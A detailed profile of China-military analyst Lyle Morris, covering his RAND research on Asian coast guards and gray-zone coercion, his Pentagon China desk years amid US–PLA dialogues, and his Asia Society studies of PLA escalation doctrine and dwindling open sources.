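# Lyle Morris: his career at RAND, the Pentagon and the Asia Society Policy Institute

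## Education, posts and dates

Lyle J. Morris is an American analyst of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Chinese Communist Party. He works at the Center for China Analysis, part of the Asia Society Policy Institute, where his title is Senior Fellow on Foreign Policy and National Security, and he writes a newsletter about the PLA. Before that he worked for about a decade at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that has long done military work. From 2019 to 2021 he was Country Director for China in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian staff that advises the US defense secretary on policy. In September 2026 he contributed to two discussions in ChinaFile, an online magazine that the Asia Society publishes, one before and one after that month's White House summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

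Nearly all the facts of Morris's career come from biographies that he or his employers supplied. The fullest is the Asia Society's *Lyle J. Morris*, which other sites have copied. ChinaFile has almost the same text, and the research firm NSI copied it word for word under *China's Views on Escalation and Crisis Management* (2025), its summary of a talk he gave in March 2025. Agreement among these pages therefore confirms little. The short author notes under his articles are more useful because they date from the time of the work, and on one point they correct the biography.

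### From Beijing to RAND

Morris earned a bachelor's degree in international business at Western Washington University. He then lived in Beijing from 2004 to 2008, according to a biography that RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, provided for a seminar he gave while at RAND. According to that biography, he studied Mandarin at both Peking and Tsinghua Universities, but his current biography lists only the Inter-University Program for Chinese Language Studies, a language school at Tsinghua. After his studies, he worked in Beijing for Dentsu Advertising and the *China Economist Journal*.

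He turned toward security at Columbia University, where he earned a master's degree in international affairs at the School of International and Public Affairs and a certificate in East Asian studies. The biographies give no year for the degree, but it fits between his departure from Beijing in 2008 and his 2010 fellowship. According to RSIS, Columbia also gave him its George C. Marshall Prize in Strategic Studies for a paper on China's experience with confidence-building measures. These measures, which he dealt with again at the Pentagon, are steps that rival states agree on to lower the risk of a war neither wants, such as announcing exercises in advance or keeping a telephone line open between headquarters.

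After his years in Beijing, Morris held two short posts in policy research. He was an intern for the Freeman Chair, the China program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and in 2010–11 he was the Next Generation Fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research, another policy institute. In January 2012 the bureau's journal, *Asia Policy*, published his long article *Incompatible Partners* (Morris, 2012). Morris argued that the 2010 downturn in US–China relations, which many observers saw as a routine dip, had deeper causes. China and the United States, he argued, had each formed a picture of itself that clashed with the other's, and he used four case studies to illustrate the clash. He recommended that both governments acknowledge the historical and cultural barriers to cooperation and work through multilateral bodies on matters of common interest.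 The abstract does not mention the weapons, ships and manuals that fill his later work.

By then he had joined RAND, a nonprofit think tank. The Douglas Aircraft Company set it up to do research for the US armed forces, according to Small Wars Journal's *RAND Corporation*. It now also covers health, education and many other subjects. The US government pays for RAND's defense research, much of it done in standing divisions such as Project AIR FORCE and, for the Army, the Arroyo Center.

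The current biography describes Morris as a senior policy analyst at RAND "from 2011-2022", but he did not hold that title throughout. The author note under his March 2013 China Brief article on China's maritime police agencies calls him a research assistant, a junior post. A ChinaFile note last updated on September 6, 2017 calls him a senior policy analyst. He therefore rose to the senior post in at most four and a half years, though the month of his promotion and any titles in between are missing. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Lyle Morris*, an author page with articles from March 2017 and October 2018, also gives the senior title, but its biography is undated and so cannot narrow the range. By the time of the RSIS seminar, he was leading projects on Asia-Pacific maritime and military affairs for US government clients.

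### Country director for China

In 2019 Morris, who had advised the government under contract at RAND, joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense as a country director. A country director handles defense policy and relations for one country. It is a staff job. The holder drafts policy papers, prepares senior officials for meetings with their foreign counterparts, and works out a common position with the Joint Staff, the regional military command and the State Department.

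China policy in OSD had its own deputy assistant secretary for most or all of Morris's time there. That official advised the department's leaders on strategies, plans and security relations concerning China, and worked in the office of the assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security affairs, according to the Department of Defense's *Chad Sbragia*. There may have been another layer of management. According to TechConnect's *Bob Sholtis*, a conference biography of a China policy adviser in the same office, the adviser worked under a director for defense relations and supported other directorates. It is unclear where Morris's desk fitted into that arrangement.

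Chad Sbragia was the deputy assistant secretary for China during part of this period. A Marine until 2012, he had served as Marine attaché in Beijing, where he negotiated an agreement on the Defense Telephone Link, a direct line between the two defense establishments. He had also been a country director himself, for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, in a military planning directorate in 2010–11. His official biography gives no dates for the deputy's post, so they have to come from other records:

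- On June 20, 2019, the official who testified on China's military ambitions was the acting deputy assistant secretary for East Asia, Morgan (2019), in *A 'World-Class' Military*. Her biography at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the body that heard her, puts China in her portfolio along with Japan, the Korean Peninsula, Mongolia and Taiwan.
- On January 14, 2020, Sbragia co-chaired talks in Beijing as deputy assistant secretary for China.
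- By September 28, 2021, Michael Chase held the post.

The separate China post thus seems to date from around mid-2019 or slightly later. Morris may have started under the East Asia deputy if he arrived early that year, but his biography gives only years. Chase had already worked in the small field of PLA studies. He wrote the article directly after Morris's in the March 2013 *China Brief*, when he was teaching at the Naval War College.

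According to his biography, Morris advised OSD on defense relations between the Department of Defense and the PLA, and also had duties in Indo-Pacific maritime security, which he knew from his RAND work on Asian coast guards. Defense relations include visits, formal talks, telephone links, and understandings about how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. The two duties overlapped, since many of the dangerous encounters between the American and Chinese militaries happen at sea or in the air above it. OSD awarded him its Medal for Exceptional Public Service. The biography does not include a citation for the medal or name any policy, paper or negotiation he worked on, so his effect on American policy in these years cannot be measured from it.

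### Talking to the PLA, 2019–2021

The official channels between the two militaries are better documented and show what a China desk had to deal with, although Morris's biographies don't mention a role for him in any particular meeting.

The broadest channel was the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual meeting of senior defense officials. At the fifteenth round, in Beijing in January 2020, Sbragia met Major General Huang Xueping, deputy director of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation. The American team came from OSD, the Joint Staff, the Indo-Pacific Command and the embassy. According to the Department of Defense's *U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2020), the two sides agreed to keep communication open, strengthen crisis prevention and management, and cooperate where their interests aligned. Chase and Huang held the next round twenty months later,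 by secure video on September 28 and 29, 2021, according to the department's *Readout of U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2021).

Defense Secretary Mark Esper telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Wei Fenghe, on August 6, 2020. The Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Dr. Mark T. Esper's Telephone Call* (2020) covers the conversation.

That autumn the two militaries added a new forum, the Crisis Communications Working Group, which first met by video on October 28 and 29, 2020. The Pentagon's readout, which LatestLY (2020) quoted from a news agency report, described a discussion of "concepts of crisis communications, crisis prevention, and crisis management". The talks were separate from the emergency line itself. The two sides agreed that it was important to establish mechanisms for timely communication, according to the Pentagon wording carried by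 Republic World (2020), but this committed them to little. The meeting came at an awkward time, days before the US presidential election. Tension over Taiwan was high, as Jo reported from Beijing in *First US-China Military Crisis Communication Meeting Ahead of Presidential Election*, and there were rumors that the Trump administration might attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. Collin Koh, a research fellow at the Singapore school, saw the group as an effort to keep worsening relations from spilling over, according to RSIS's *China-US Tension* (2020).

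Less than seven weeks later another channel failed. Since 1998 the two militaries had met regularly under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air, which concerned both of Morris's subjects. They had agreed to meet online in December 2020 because of the pandemic. The PLA then declined to take part, according to the American account in the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020). One successful meeting did little to guarantee the next, even when the subject was avoiding accidents.

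The working group continued after Morris left government and held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026. Cynthia Carras, principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), led the American side. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, of the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation, led the Chinese side. According to the department's account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed that practical communication measures are important for reducing risk and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis.

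China's defense ministry confirmed the meeting on November 13, when its spokesperson, Chen Xi, answered a question about military contacts and reports that the US defense secretary might soon visit China. He said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed and how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). The ministry's own text, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), is much the same.

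The department calls the group annual, but it has met four times in six years. The published results have also changed little. The parties agreed in 2020 that mechanisms for timely communication were important, and in 2026 that practical communication measures were. Readouts are deliberately short on detail and may omit real progress, but neither government's account of the November meeting includes a new mechanism.

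### The overlapping dates and the move to the Asia Society

The biography lists Morris at RAND from 2011 to 2022 and in OSD from 2019 to 2021. None of his published biographies explains the overlap. RAND may have lent him to the Pentagon under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US law that lets an employee of an eligible nonprofit work in a federal agency for a limited term and then return. He could also have taken leave, or resigned and come back.

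His publications do not settle the dates of his Pentagon post either. RAND's *Lyle J. Morris*, a list of 34 items, has three from 2020, none from 2021, two from 2022 and three from 2023. The gap in 2021 suggests that he was working elsewhere, but reports can appear long after the work is done. The 2023 reports came out after he had left RAND, and he may have finished the research for the 2020 titles before he went to the Pentagon.

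The date he moved from RAND to the Asia Society is also missing. He was at the Asia Society by September 7, 2022, when Asia Society (2022) announced the launch of the Center for China Analysis and listed him among its senior fellows. The announcement describes a team of full-time and part-time fellows, so he may still have been working at RAND.

The center formally opened on October 3, 2022, with Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, as founding chair and the China scholar Bates Gill as executive director. It aims to provide policymakers with analysis of China's politics, economy and society, and of how China's foreign and security policy affects the rest of the world. Its parent, the Asia Society, is a nonpartisan nonprofit that John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded in 1956. Morris's title comes from one of the center's five research fields, foreign policy and national security.

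## Research at RAND on coast guards and Chinese forces

Morris wrote most of his RAND reports with co-authors. He was the sole author of three pieces on coast guards, from 2013 to 2017, which show his own thinking most clearly. They deal with the patrol ships that China and its neighbors send to disputed islands, reefs and fishing grounds.

### Why a state sends a coast guard

States in East and Southeast Asia used to press their claims at sea mainly with navies, but by the mid-2010s several were sending coast guards instead. In *Blunt Defenders of Sovereignty*, Morris (2017) examined the reasons for this change and its effects.

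Part of the answer is that warships and coast guard cutters are built and crewed differently. A warship has a thick hull, heavy weapons and a crew trained for war. A cutter has a thinner hull and usually only light guns, and its crew is supposed to increase pressure gradually, using the least force that will make a civilian vessel comply. Sending a warship to arrest fishermen may lead the other side to send its own warships, and a crisis would be far harder to contain if a warship were accidentally sunk than if a patrol boat were.

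A police patrol also implies that the water already belongs to the state and that its domestic laws apply there. Chinese scholars and officials told Morris that Beijing wanted to demilitarize the disputes, but also to show rivals that it regarded these areas as Chinese territory. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states rights over fish, oil and gas in an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from shore, but it does not specify what kind of ship should enforce those rights.

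Coast guards can still make a dispute more dangerous because, Morris argues, the least destructive vessels often have the boldest crews. Fishermen and coast guard crews are more willing to ram and block other vessels because they know they are not using their country's strongest weapons, and because a government can deny that it sent the fishermen. A collision between two small boats may then draw in nearby warships. Morris derived this pattern from a single standoff in 2014, so it is better read as a hypothesis.

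Calling an action law enforcement does not make it lawful. In 2000 Suriname's navy ordered an oil rig out of waters that Guyana also claimed, and warned of consequences if it stayed. Suriname called this law enforcement. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 2007 that force may be used to enforce the law at sea if it is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary, but that this warning was more like a threat of military action than law enforcement. In July 2016 another tribunal found that Chinese law enforcement ships had repeatedly broken the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

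Morris inferred from the two rulings that a court would find many Chinese coast guard tactics unlawful. That inference seems reasonable for ramming, but he conceded that the Suriname case covers only a small part of the possible conduct, and the 2016 ruling was about dangerous navigation, not the use of force.

### The merger of China's maritime agencies

Morris had written about Chinese patrol ships four years earlier, when Beijing reorganized the agencies that ran them. On March 10, 2013, a senior official announced that China would bring four of its five maritime law enforcement agencies together under the State Oceanic Administration, a civilian body. Eighteen days later, *Taming the Five Dragons?* (Morris, 2013) explained the plan and its possible effects.

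The agencies answered to different ministries, and their duties overlapped. Each had its own piers, ships and communications. They competed for money and status, and sometimes to be the most aggressive in asserting China's claims. If this rivalry was causing some of the clashes at sea, merging the agencies could reduce them.

Morris also saw a problem with Beijing's control over escalation. That month Japan's Kyodo News reported that senior Chinese officers had admitted that a Chinese warship locked its fire-control radar, which guides weapons, onto a Japanese destroyer. The crew had not asked fleet command or navy headquarters for approval. China's government was planning a State Oceanic Commission to coordinate policy at a higher level, and Morris thought it might improve that control. He cautioned that it was still unclear how the commission and the administration would divide authority,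 or how much influence the military would have.

Morris reported in 2017 that the new China Coast Guard had repainted most of its ships and issued new uniforms, but US officials told him that vested interests were holding up the merger. The old agencies still ran their own patrols, and most ships did not mix officers from the four services. According to one Chinese coast guard official, officers wore the new uniform only on "national security" patrols.

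Chinese conduct at sea had meanwhile become rougher. Until about 2011, Chinese crews who met foreign vessels in disputed waters usually questioned them and declared Chinese sovereignty by radio. In rare cases they used floodlights or aimed water cannon near a ship. After that they began ramming foreign ships and firing water cannon into the cabins, and Chinese fishing boats increasingly acted as proxies for the coast guard and navy.

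The merger did not bring the calm that Morris had thought possible. A year later, China placed an oil rig about 120 nautical miles from the Vietnamese coast and kept it there from May to July 2014, in the best-coordinated Chinese operation in his study. According to a Vietnamese report, 102 to 108 Chinese vessels were around the rig, including 37 to 39 from the coast guard and 30 fishing boats. A Chinese trawler rammed and sank a wooden Vietnamese fishing boat, and a Vietnamese coast guard vessel rescued the crew. Better coordination may have made it easier for Beijing to apply pressure deliberately.

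### Counting ships

The 2017 study compares the coast guards of China, Japan, Vietnam and the Philippines. Morris interviewed coast guard officers, naval officers and academics in all four countries, and drew on government reports and news coverage. An institute for US–China relations within RAND gave financial support. For fleet size he estimated total tonnage, the combined displacement of each country's ships:

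| Country | Tons in 2010 | Tons added, 2010–16 | Tons in 2016 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 110,000 | 80,000 | 190,000 | 73% |
| Japan | 70,500 | 35,000 | 105,500 | 50% |
| Vietnam | 20,500 | 15,000 | 35,500 | 73% |
| Philippines | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100% |

Percentage growth is a poor measure of the balance at sea. The Philippines doubled its fleet, the fastest growth of the four, but its gap with China widened from 100,000 tons to 170,000. China's fleet outweighed the other three combined by 9,000 tons in 2010 and by 29,000 in 2016.

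Morris called these figures rough approximations. They include ships still under construction and leave out some agencies, such as Vietnam's fisheries force. They are good enough to rank the fleets but not to measure small differences between them. His budget figures are even rougher. He put China's spending at about $8.7 billion for 2011–15 and Japan's at $7.5 billion, but for Vietnam he assumed 5 percent of the defense budget.

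Size matters because coast guards in these disputes try to outnumber the other side. They make few arrests, because arrests would cause diplomatic trouble. The study's clearest example is the 2012 standoff at Scarborough Shoal, which lies 124 nautical miles from the main Philippine island of Luzon, inside the Philippine exclusive economic zone.

On April 8, sailors from the Philippine navy's flagship found corals, clams and live sharks aboard a Chinese fishing boat. When they tried to board a second boat, two Chinese patrol ships of 1,500 tons each moved between them. Two days later President Benigno Aquino withdrew the warship and sent a 1,000-ton coast guard cutter, hoping to calm the situation. China had by then added a 2,500-ton cutter, so the Philippine cutter faced three Chinese ships. At one point in May, 97 Chinese vessels were near the shoal, five of them coast guard ships and the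 rest fishing and auxiliary boats. The Philippines kept one cutter there at a time and had also sent a fisheries boat of about 100 tons.

Both sides began to pull back on June 4, reportedly under a deal brokered by the US State Department. Within days the Chinese ships returned, and Beijing denied there had ever been a deal. The Chinese later tied a rope across the entrance. Aquino's decision to replace the warship lowered the risk of a naval clash, but it made the standoff a contest over who had more ships, which the Philippines could not win.

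Chinese coast guard ships behaved differently around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They usually arrived in pairs, followed a predictable route and left within 14 hours. The number of ships entering the territorial sea fell from 188 in 2013 to 86 in 2015. Morris suggested that Beijing was more careful there because Japan could respond in ways that smaller countries could not, but he did not expect this to last forever. In August 2016 China sent 36 coast guard ships into the territorial sea, along with 200 to 300 fishing boats in the waters just outside it.

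Much of the evidence on Chinese tactics in the South China Sea comes from Vietnamese and Philippine officials, whose governments are parties to the disputes. The evidence on Scarborough Shoal has some outside support, because the 2016 tribunal considered two expert reports and ruled against China over its ships' conduct there.

Morris recommended that the claimants negotiate a code of conduct among themselves. He also proposed a forum for the coast guards of China and Southeast Asia, modeled on a North Pacific one in which China, Japan, Russia and the United States already shared information and held exercises. These are confidence-building measures, the subject of his prize-winning paper at Columbia.

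In March 2017 the Center for Strategic and International Studies published a shorter article by Morris through its Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative. It was written partly for American policymakers, and its recommendations were more military. Morris called for regular joint exercises between coast guards and navies, and for faster command links among naval, government and civilian crews. He also wanted war games devoted entirely to coast guards, fishing vessels and maritime militia, the fishing crews that a state organizes to support its claims. Such games could help planners decide when to use force and what they could do short of it.

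The shorter article is less reliable than the study on the origin of ramming and other aggressive tactics. In the article, Morris attributed them to the 2013 merger, although in the study he had dated the change to about 2011. He continued to write about the military side of the subject, and RAND lists a 2018 piece by him on cooperation between navies and coast guards in East Asia.

### Reports written in teams

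Morris's joint reports cover a much wider range of subjects. In *Chinese Engagement in Africa*, Hanauer and Morris (2014) asked what China and African countries wanted from each other and whether China's presence in Africa threatened the United States. Most earlier work had looked only at China's gains or only at the effects on Africa. Hanauer and Morris studied how each side adjusted to the other, using opinion polls among other evidence.

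They found that African governments generally welcomed Chinese money and construction, while parts of the public objected to poor working conditions, environmental damage and lost jobs. China had changed some of its practices in response. They concluded that the United States and China were not strategic rivals in Africa, and that the United States would influence Chinese conduct more by supporting democracy and accountability in African countries than by pressuring China. Erickson (2014), a specialist on China's military, predicted that the report would long be a standard reference.

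*Emerging Trends in China's Development of Unmanned Systems*, published in March 2015, was an early survey of Chinese drones in the air, on the water and underwater (Chase, Gunness and colleagues, 2015). Morris was the third of five authors, and the first was Michael Chase, who later became a Pentagon official. The team read Chinese technical journals, news reports and military enthusiasts' forums to find out which drones China was building and how it might use them.

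The main interest then was surveillance, including finding distant targets for missiles. At least 15 Chinese research teams were reportedly working on unmanned boats and submarines. Chase and colleagues also expected China to become a leading exporter because its drones were cheap and it placed few restrictions on sales. They described the work as exploratory and left open how China would handle policy on autonomous systems.

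The report's main case resembles those in Morris's coast guard work. On September 9, 2013, China flew an unarmed drone near the Senkaku Islands, and Japan scrambled fighter jets. Japan's prime minister then approved a plan to engage drones that entered the country's airspace. China's defense ministry replied that shooting one down would be an act of war. The report is now mainly of historical interest. Kania's testimony to a US commission, which also covered the PLA's work on AI, listed it among earlier analyses of Chinese unmanned systems.

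The joint report closest to Morris's own research is *Gaining Competitive Advantage in the Gray Zone* (2019), on which he was the first of six authors. It is about how the United States should respond to gray zone coercion by Russia and China, meaning coercion that goes beyond normal peacetime conduct but stays below armed conflict. In spring 2018 the team did field research in 11 countries, including Poland, Japan, Vietnam and the Philippines, according to RAND's *Response Options for Coercive Aggression Below the Threshold of Major War*, an excerpt from the report. They also interviewed officials and scholars in Washington and reviewed earlier writing on deterrence.

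Morris and his co-authors advised Washington to sort hostile acts by severity. They recommended threatening a definite response to a small number of aggressive acts, discouraging moderate ones over time, and using resilience and competition against persistent low-level pressure, which nobody can fully deter. They judged the United States ill prepared for this but saw an opportunity, because Russian and Chinese coercion was making other countries more willing to work with Washington.

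No department was an obvious home for such a strategy, so the team set out two ways to run it, either through a presidential order coordinated by the National Security Council or through a new office under a special representative reporting to the president. They left to later research which responses would work best against a particular act and how Russia and China would react. This is a large gap, because the strategy depends partly on deterrence.

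The concept is disputed. One RAND definition describes the gray zone as consequential steps to change the status quo that stay just below the level that would trigger an armed response. *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019), a critique published that summer by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, objected that this covers almost everything states do short of war. Morris's team used a definition that required coercion, which rules out ordinary trade and diplomacy but still covers a very broad range of actions, from online propaganda to ramming ships.

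These reports are weaker evidence of Morris's own opinions than the coast guard articles. The Online Books Page lists 14 authors for *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (2015), a RAND comparison of the two countries' forces from 1996 to 2017, without separating their contributions. Government sponsors also helped decide which questions RAND studied. RAND numbered the Africa report RR-521-OSD and the report by Chase and colleagues RR-990-OSD. "OSD" presumably stands for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which would mean that Morris was writing for the office years before he joined it. RAND states that its reports are peer reviewed and need not reflect its sponsors' opinions.

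The joint reports show what Morris worked on and with whom. The three published after he left RAND are about the Arctic and US military access to Asian countries in wartime.

### How others have used the coast guard work

In 2018 China moved its coast guard from civilian control to the People's Armed Police, which is under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. The move made Morris's account of the coast guard's organization out of date, but strengthened his point that policing and national defense were becoming less distinct. Marc Zlomek, a captain in the US Coast Guard, based a proposal on the change.

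The two countries' defense departments agreed in 2014 on rules for safe encounters between their military vessels. A year later their presidents promised similar rules for coast guards, but no agreement followed. Zlomek (2021), in *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*, argued that no new agreement was needed because China's coast guard was now plainly a military service, so both sides could voluntarily apply the existing rules to it. He called Morris a "well-versed commentator" and quoted his phrase "blunt defenders of sovereignty" to show why shared rules were urgent. He also cited a 2018 article by Morris on the Chinese coast guard's move to military command.

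Eric Cooper drew more narrowly on Morris's work in *The Era of Coast Guards* (2024), a RAND paper that proposed a combined force of Indo-Pacific coast guards under American leadership. It would resemble the 38-nation naval force based in Bahrain, with task forces for tracking ships, training partners and stopping illegal fishing. Cooper argued that a coast guard would be less likely than the US Navy to raise tensions with China. Morris's reasoning was similar, but Cooper's notes cite only the 2019 gray zone report, for its definition, and not the coast guard study. Morris's forum would have included China, while Cooper's force is meant to counterbalance it.

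Cooper presented the idea to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2024, in testimony that RAND published as *Strengthening Cooperative International Maritime Law Enforcement in the Indo-Pacific* (2024). Two months earlier, the leaders of the United States, Japan and the Philippines had opposed the "dangerous and coercive use" of coast guard and militia vessels in the South China Sea in a joint statement quoted in Harvard International Review's *The Coast Guard*.

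## Studies of Chinese military doctrine at the Asia Society

At the Asia Society Policy Institute, Morris has been the sole author of two works on the PLA's doctrinal texts, the books and manuals that set out how it thinks about war and plans to fight. "China's Views on Escalation and Crisis Management and Implications for the United States", which the institute published on January 22, 2025, explains how the PLA expects to handle a crisis with the United States. In the second, an essay of July 2026, he warns that outsiders are losing the sources they need to explain the PLA's thinking.

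### Effective control

Morris read PLA strategists, authoritative Chinese sources and Western scholarship for the 2025 paper, according to *China's View on Escalation and Crisis Management*, a podcast interview by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute. The account of the argument below comes from NSI's summary of his March 2025 talk.

China regards tension with the United States as inevitable, because its power is growing and the two countries' aims conflict. It has therefore developed a concept called effective control (youxiao kongzhi) to guide political and military decisions as a crisis unfolds. The concept combines deterrence, which keeps an adversary from acting, with compellence, which makes an adversary change its behavior. In Morris's reading, China uses deterrence mainly to keep the risk of war low until conditions for fighting are more favorable, so its restraint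 depends on the balance of forces.

The best-known discussion of effective control is in the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook that treats deterrence and crisis management as subjects for scientific study and testing. Morris divides the concept into four elements. To see how they might work, suppose a Chinese coast guard cutter rams a Philippine supply boat at a disputed reef and a Filipino sailor drowns. The United States, which has a defense treaty with the Philippines, sends a destroyer.

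- **Effectively shaping the situation** means influencing events by communicating with both the adversary and the Chinese public. Beijing might release its own video of the collision within hours, blame the Philippine captain and warn Washington to stay away.
- **Controlling the escalation of the crisis** means achieving China's aims without a conventional war. China might ring the reef with coast guard and fishing boats, as it did at Scarborough Shoal in 2012, and keep its warships at a distance. If the Philippine boats stopped trying to get through, it would have won the reef without firing a shot.
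- **Curbing the war** means using limited attacks, such as cyberattacks or strikes on infrastructure, to make the adversary give in. If the destroyer escorted the next supply boat to the reef, China might shut down the computers of a Philippine port and threaten to do worse.
- **Winning the war** means using every available resource once full-scale fighting begins. Chinese missiles and aircraft would attack the destroyer and the bases that support it.

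The third element is the most dangerous because Beijing might attack the port to stop a war, and Manila and Washington could easily take the attack as the start of one. In *Planning for Escalation*, a study for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Alison Kaufman found that Chinese writings on escalation barely acknowledge that an opponent may see a supposedly calming step differently. They also leave unclear what the PLA would do in a situation it had not evaluated beforehand. Kaufman warned that such gaps could make Beijing overconfident about its control of a crisis.

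*Effective Control*, a 2022 paper from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, had divided the same concept into three elements. The first is "establishing posture" in peacetime, when China makes up for its strategic weaknesses, keeps its borderlands stable and works against Taiwanese separatism, generally without violence. The second is preventing and controlling crises while using them to advance Chinese interests. The third is war itself, which China would try to win quickly and cheaply while limiting its intensity and scope.

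Morris adds most to the third of these. He separates limited attacks meant to make an enemy back down from an all-out effort to win, whereas the Air Force account puts both under the control of war. This distinction lets a planner ask what would make Beijing go from shutting down a port to sinking a destroyer. Morris also gives more attention to the public contest over who is to blame. The Air Force account is better on the long preparation before a crisis and more explicit that China may see a crisis as an opportunity. Both accounts rely on the same 2013 textbook, so their agreement on the main outline is weak evidence that the PLA would behave this way.

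Morris advised American officials to learn the concept and its specific language. He also wanted them to keep China from controlling the story of a crisis, to show that China would face significant consequences for gray zone coercion, and to make clear that the United States and its allies would respond decisively. In the reef crisis, Washington and Manila might publish the Philippine crew's video before Beijing published its own, impose sanctions on the owners of the fishing boats, and state in advance how they would respond to an attack on a port.

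A warning of this kind works only if Beijing reads it as Washington intends. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, described a closed-door crisis simulation, which he had helped organize, between American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This was a single exercise, but Morris's advice depends on the same kind of signal.

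### Old textbooks and closed journals

By the summer of 2026, the main source on effective control was 13 years old. Morris (2026) argued in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that outdated sources were a problem for the whole field. The essay appeared on July 2 in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine. He wrote that the PLA was neither updating its main doctrinal texts nor releasing new ones, so analysts had to infer its current thinking from books that predate its last major reorganization.

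*Science of Military Strategy* is the most important of these texts. Active-duty specialists write it, and Chinese officers study it in military schools. China's two leading military institutes have produced six editions over four decades. Morris considers the 2013 edition, by the Academy of Military Sciences, the most authoritative because of its detail and its authors. The National Defense University's 2020 edition has new sections on technology but mostly repeats older ideas, and it predates the recent conflicts in Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela. Morris asked about a newer edition at a track two dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts from two countries. His PLA counterparts suggested that neither institute was about to release one.

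The main text on how the PLA would fight, *Science of Campaigns*, is even older. It dates from 2006 and covers operations such as blockades and island landings. It predates the joint theater commands that the PLA set up in 2016 and the PLA's turn to intelligentized warfare, its term for warfare in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and acting. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines for joint operations that might bring the subject up to date, but the PLA has not made the full text available. The manual for China's missile force dates from 2004, before that force became a full military service.

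Periodicals used to fill some of the gaps. But *China Military Science*, one of the two journals that Morris considers most authoritative, no longer appears to be open to the public. Several years ago the PLA also ended public access to its air force and navy newspapers. Its main newspaper, *PLA Daily*, is still open, but Morris finds that it contains a lot of political jargon and little detail about how China would fight a high-tech war.

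In February 2025 China also issued rules on military information online. They forbid people to produce, copy, publish or spread military secrets, defense industry secrets and other undisclosed information, including details of weapons tests, exercises, deployments and the structure of military units. Morris and Gao (2025) reported in *PLA Watch #1*, the first issue of Morris's newsletter, that the state secrets administration announced the rules on February 9, with the endorsement of ten party agencies, and that they would take effect on March 1. The later essay gives the date as February 8 and names the Cyberspace Administration of China as the agency.

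Morris and Gao gave an example of what outsiders could lose. In December 2024, people in two Chinese cities filmed what many observers took for a new stealth fighter. The defense ministry did not acknowledge the flight, so images posted online were among the only evidence of it. Morris and Gao expected the rules to reduce such sharing. In July 2026 Morris wrote more cautiously that the effects were still unclear, although early signs suggested a chilling effect. In the same essay he credited Chinese social media accounts with some of the best real-time analysis of PLA weapons, so the rules had evidently not shut off that source more than a year after they took effect.

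### What open sources still reveal

Two studies from early 2026 show how much outsiders can still learn. The first, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), is a RAND study whose four authors include Michael Chase, Morris's former co-author. It reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. The articles date from January 2024 to July 2025, so they are far more recent than any textbook.

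The articles show a military trying above all to speed up its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers want AI to combine information from different sensors, coordinate groups of drones and move data faster. Logistics is another important use. The articles also discuss weaknesses fairly frankly, including a shortage of data and commanders who know too little about AI.

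Wang and colleagues found less evidence about uses of AI closer to combat. They found only conceptual discussion of faster decision-making and coordinated groups of machines, with no concrete applications. They also found little about the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, and could not tell whether PLA researchers were uninterested in that risk, left it to civilians, or wrote about it in classified or internal journals. Many journals did not offer full texts online, so the team sometimes worked from abstracts. They also cautioned that academic articles may not reflect what PLA units do.

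Their list of journals partly supports Morris's complaint. Most are technical publications on subjects such as automation, missiles and computer engineering, and the list omits *China Military Science*. Morris had described defense industry journals as too technical for anyone but mathematicians and engineers. The RAND study suggests that he underestimated their value, but the journals deal much more with how to build a system than with when a commander would use it.

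Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) wrote the second study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA had published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies, especially ones that had not worked with it before. They closely reviewed many of those that concerned command, intelligence and targeting. Some requests were surprisingly specific. One sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others sought ways to detect American ships and submarines, predict political unrest from news and social media, or make deepfakes.

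Many of the budgets were small, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests show what it wanted to buy, but not whether it adopted the products or how well they worked.

Together, the studies weaken the broad claim that open sources are becoming scarce, because the PLA was still publishing more material on military technology than a small team could read closely. The narrower claim about doctrine holds up better, since Probasco and colleagues themselves cited a translation of the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* for the PLA's basic view of information in war. The procurement requests are also no longer accessible online.

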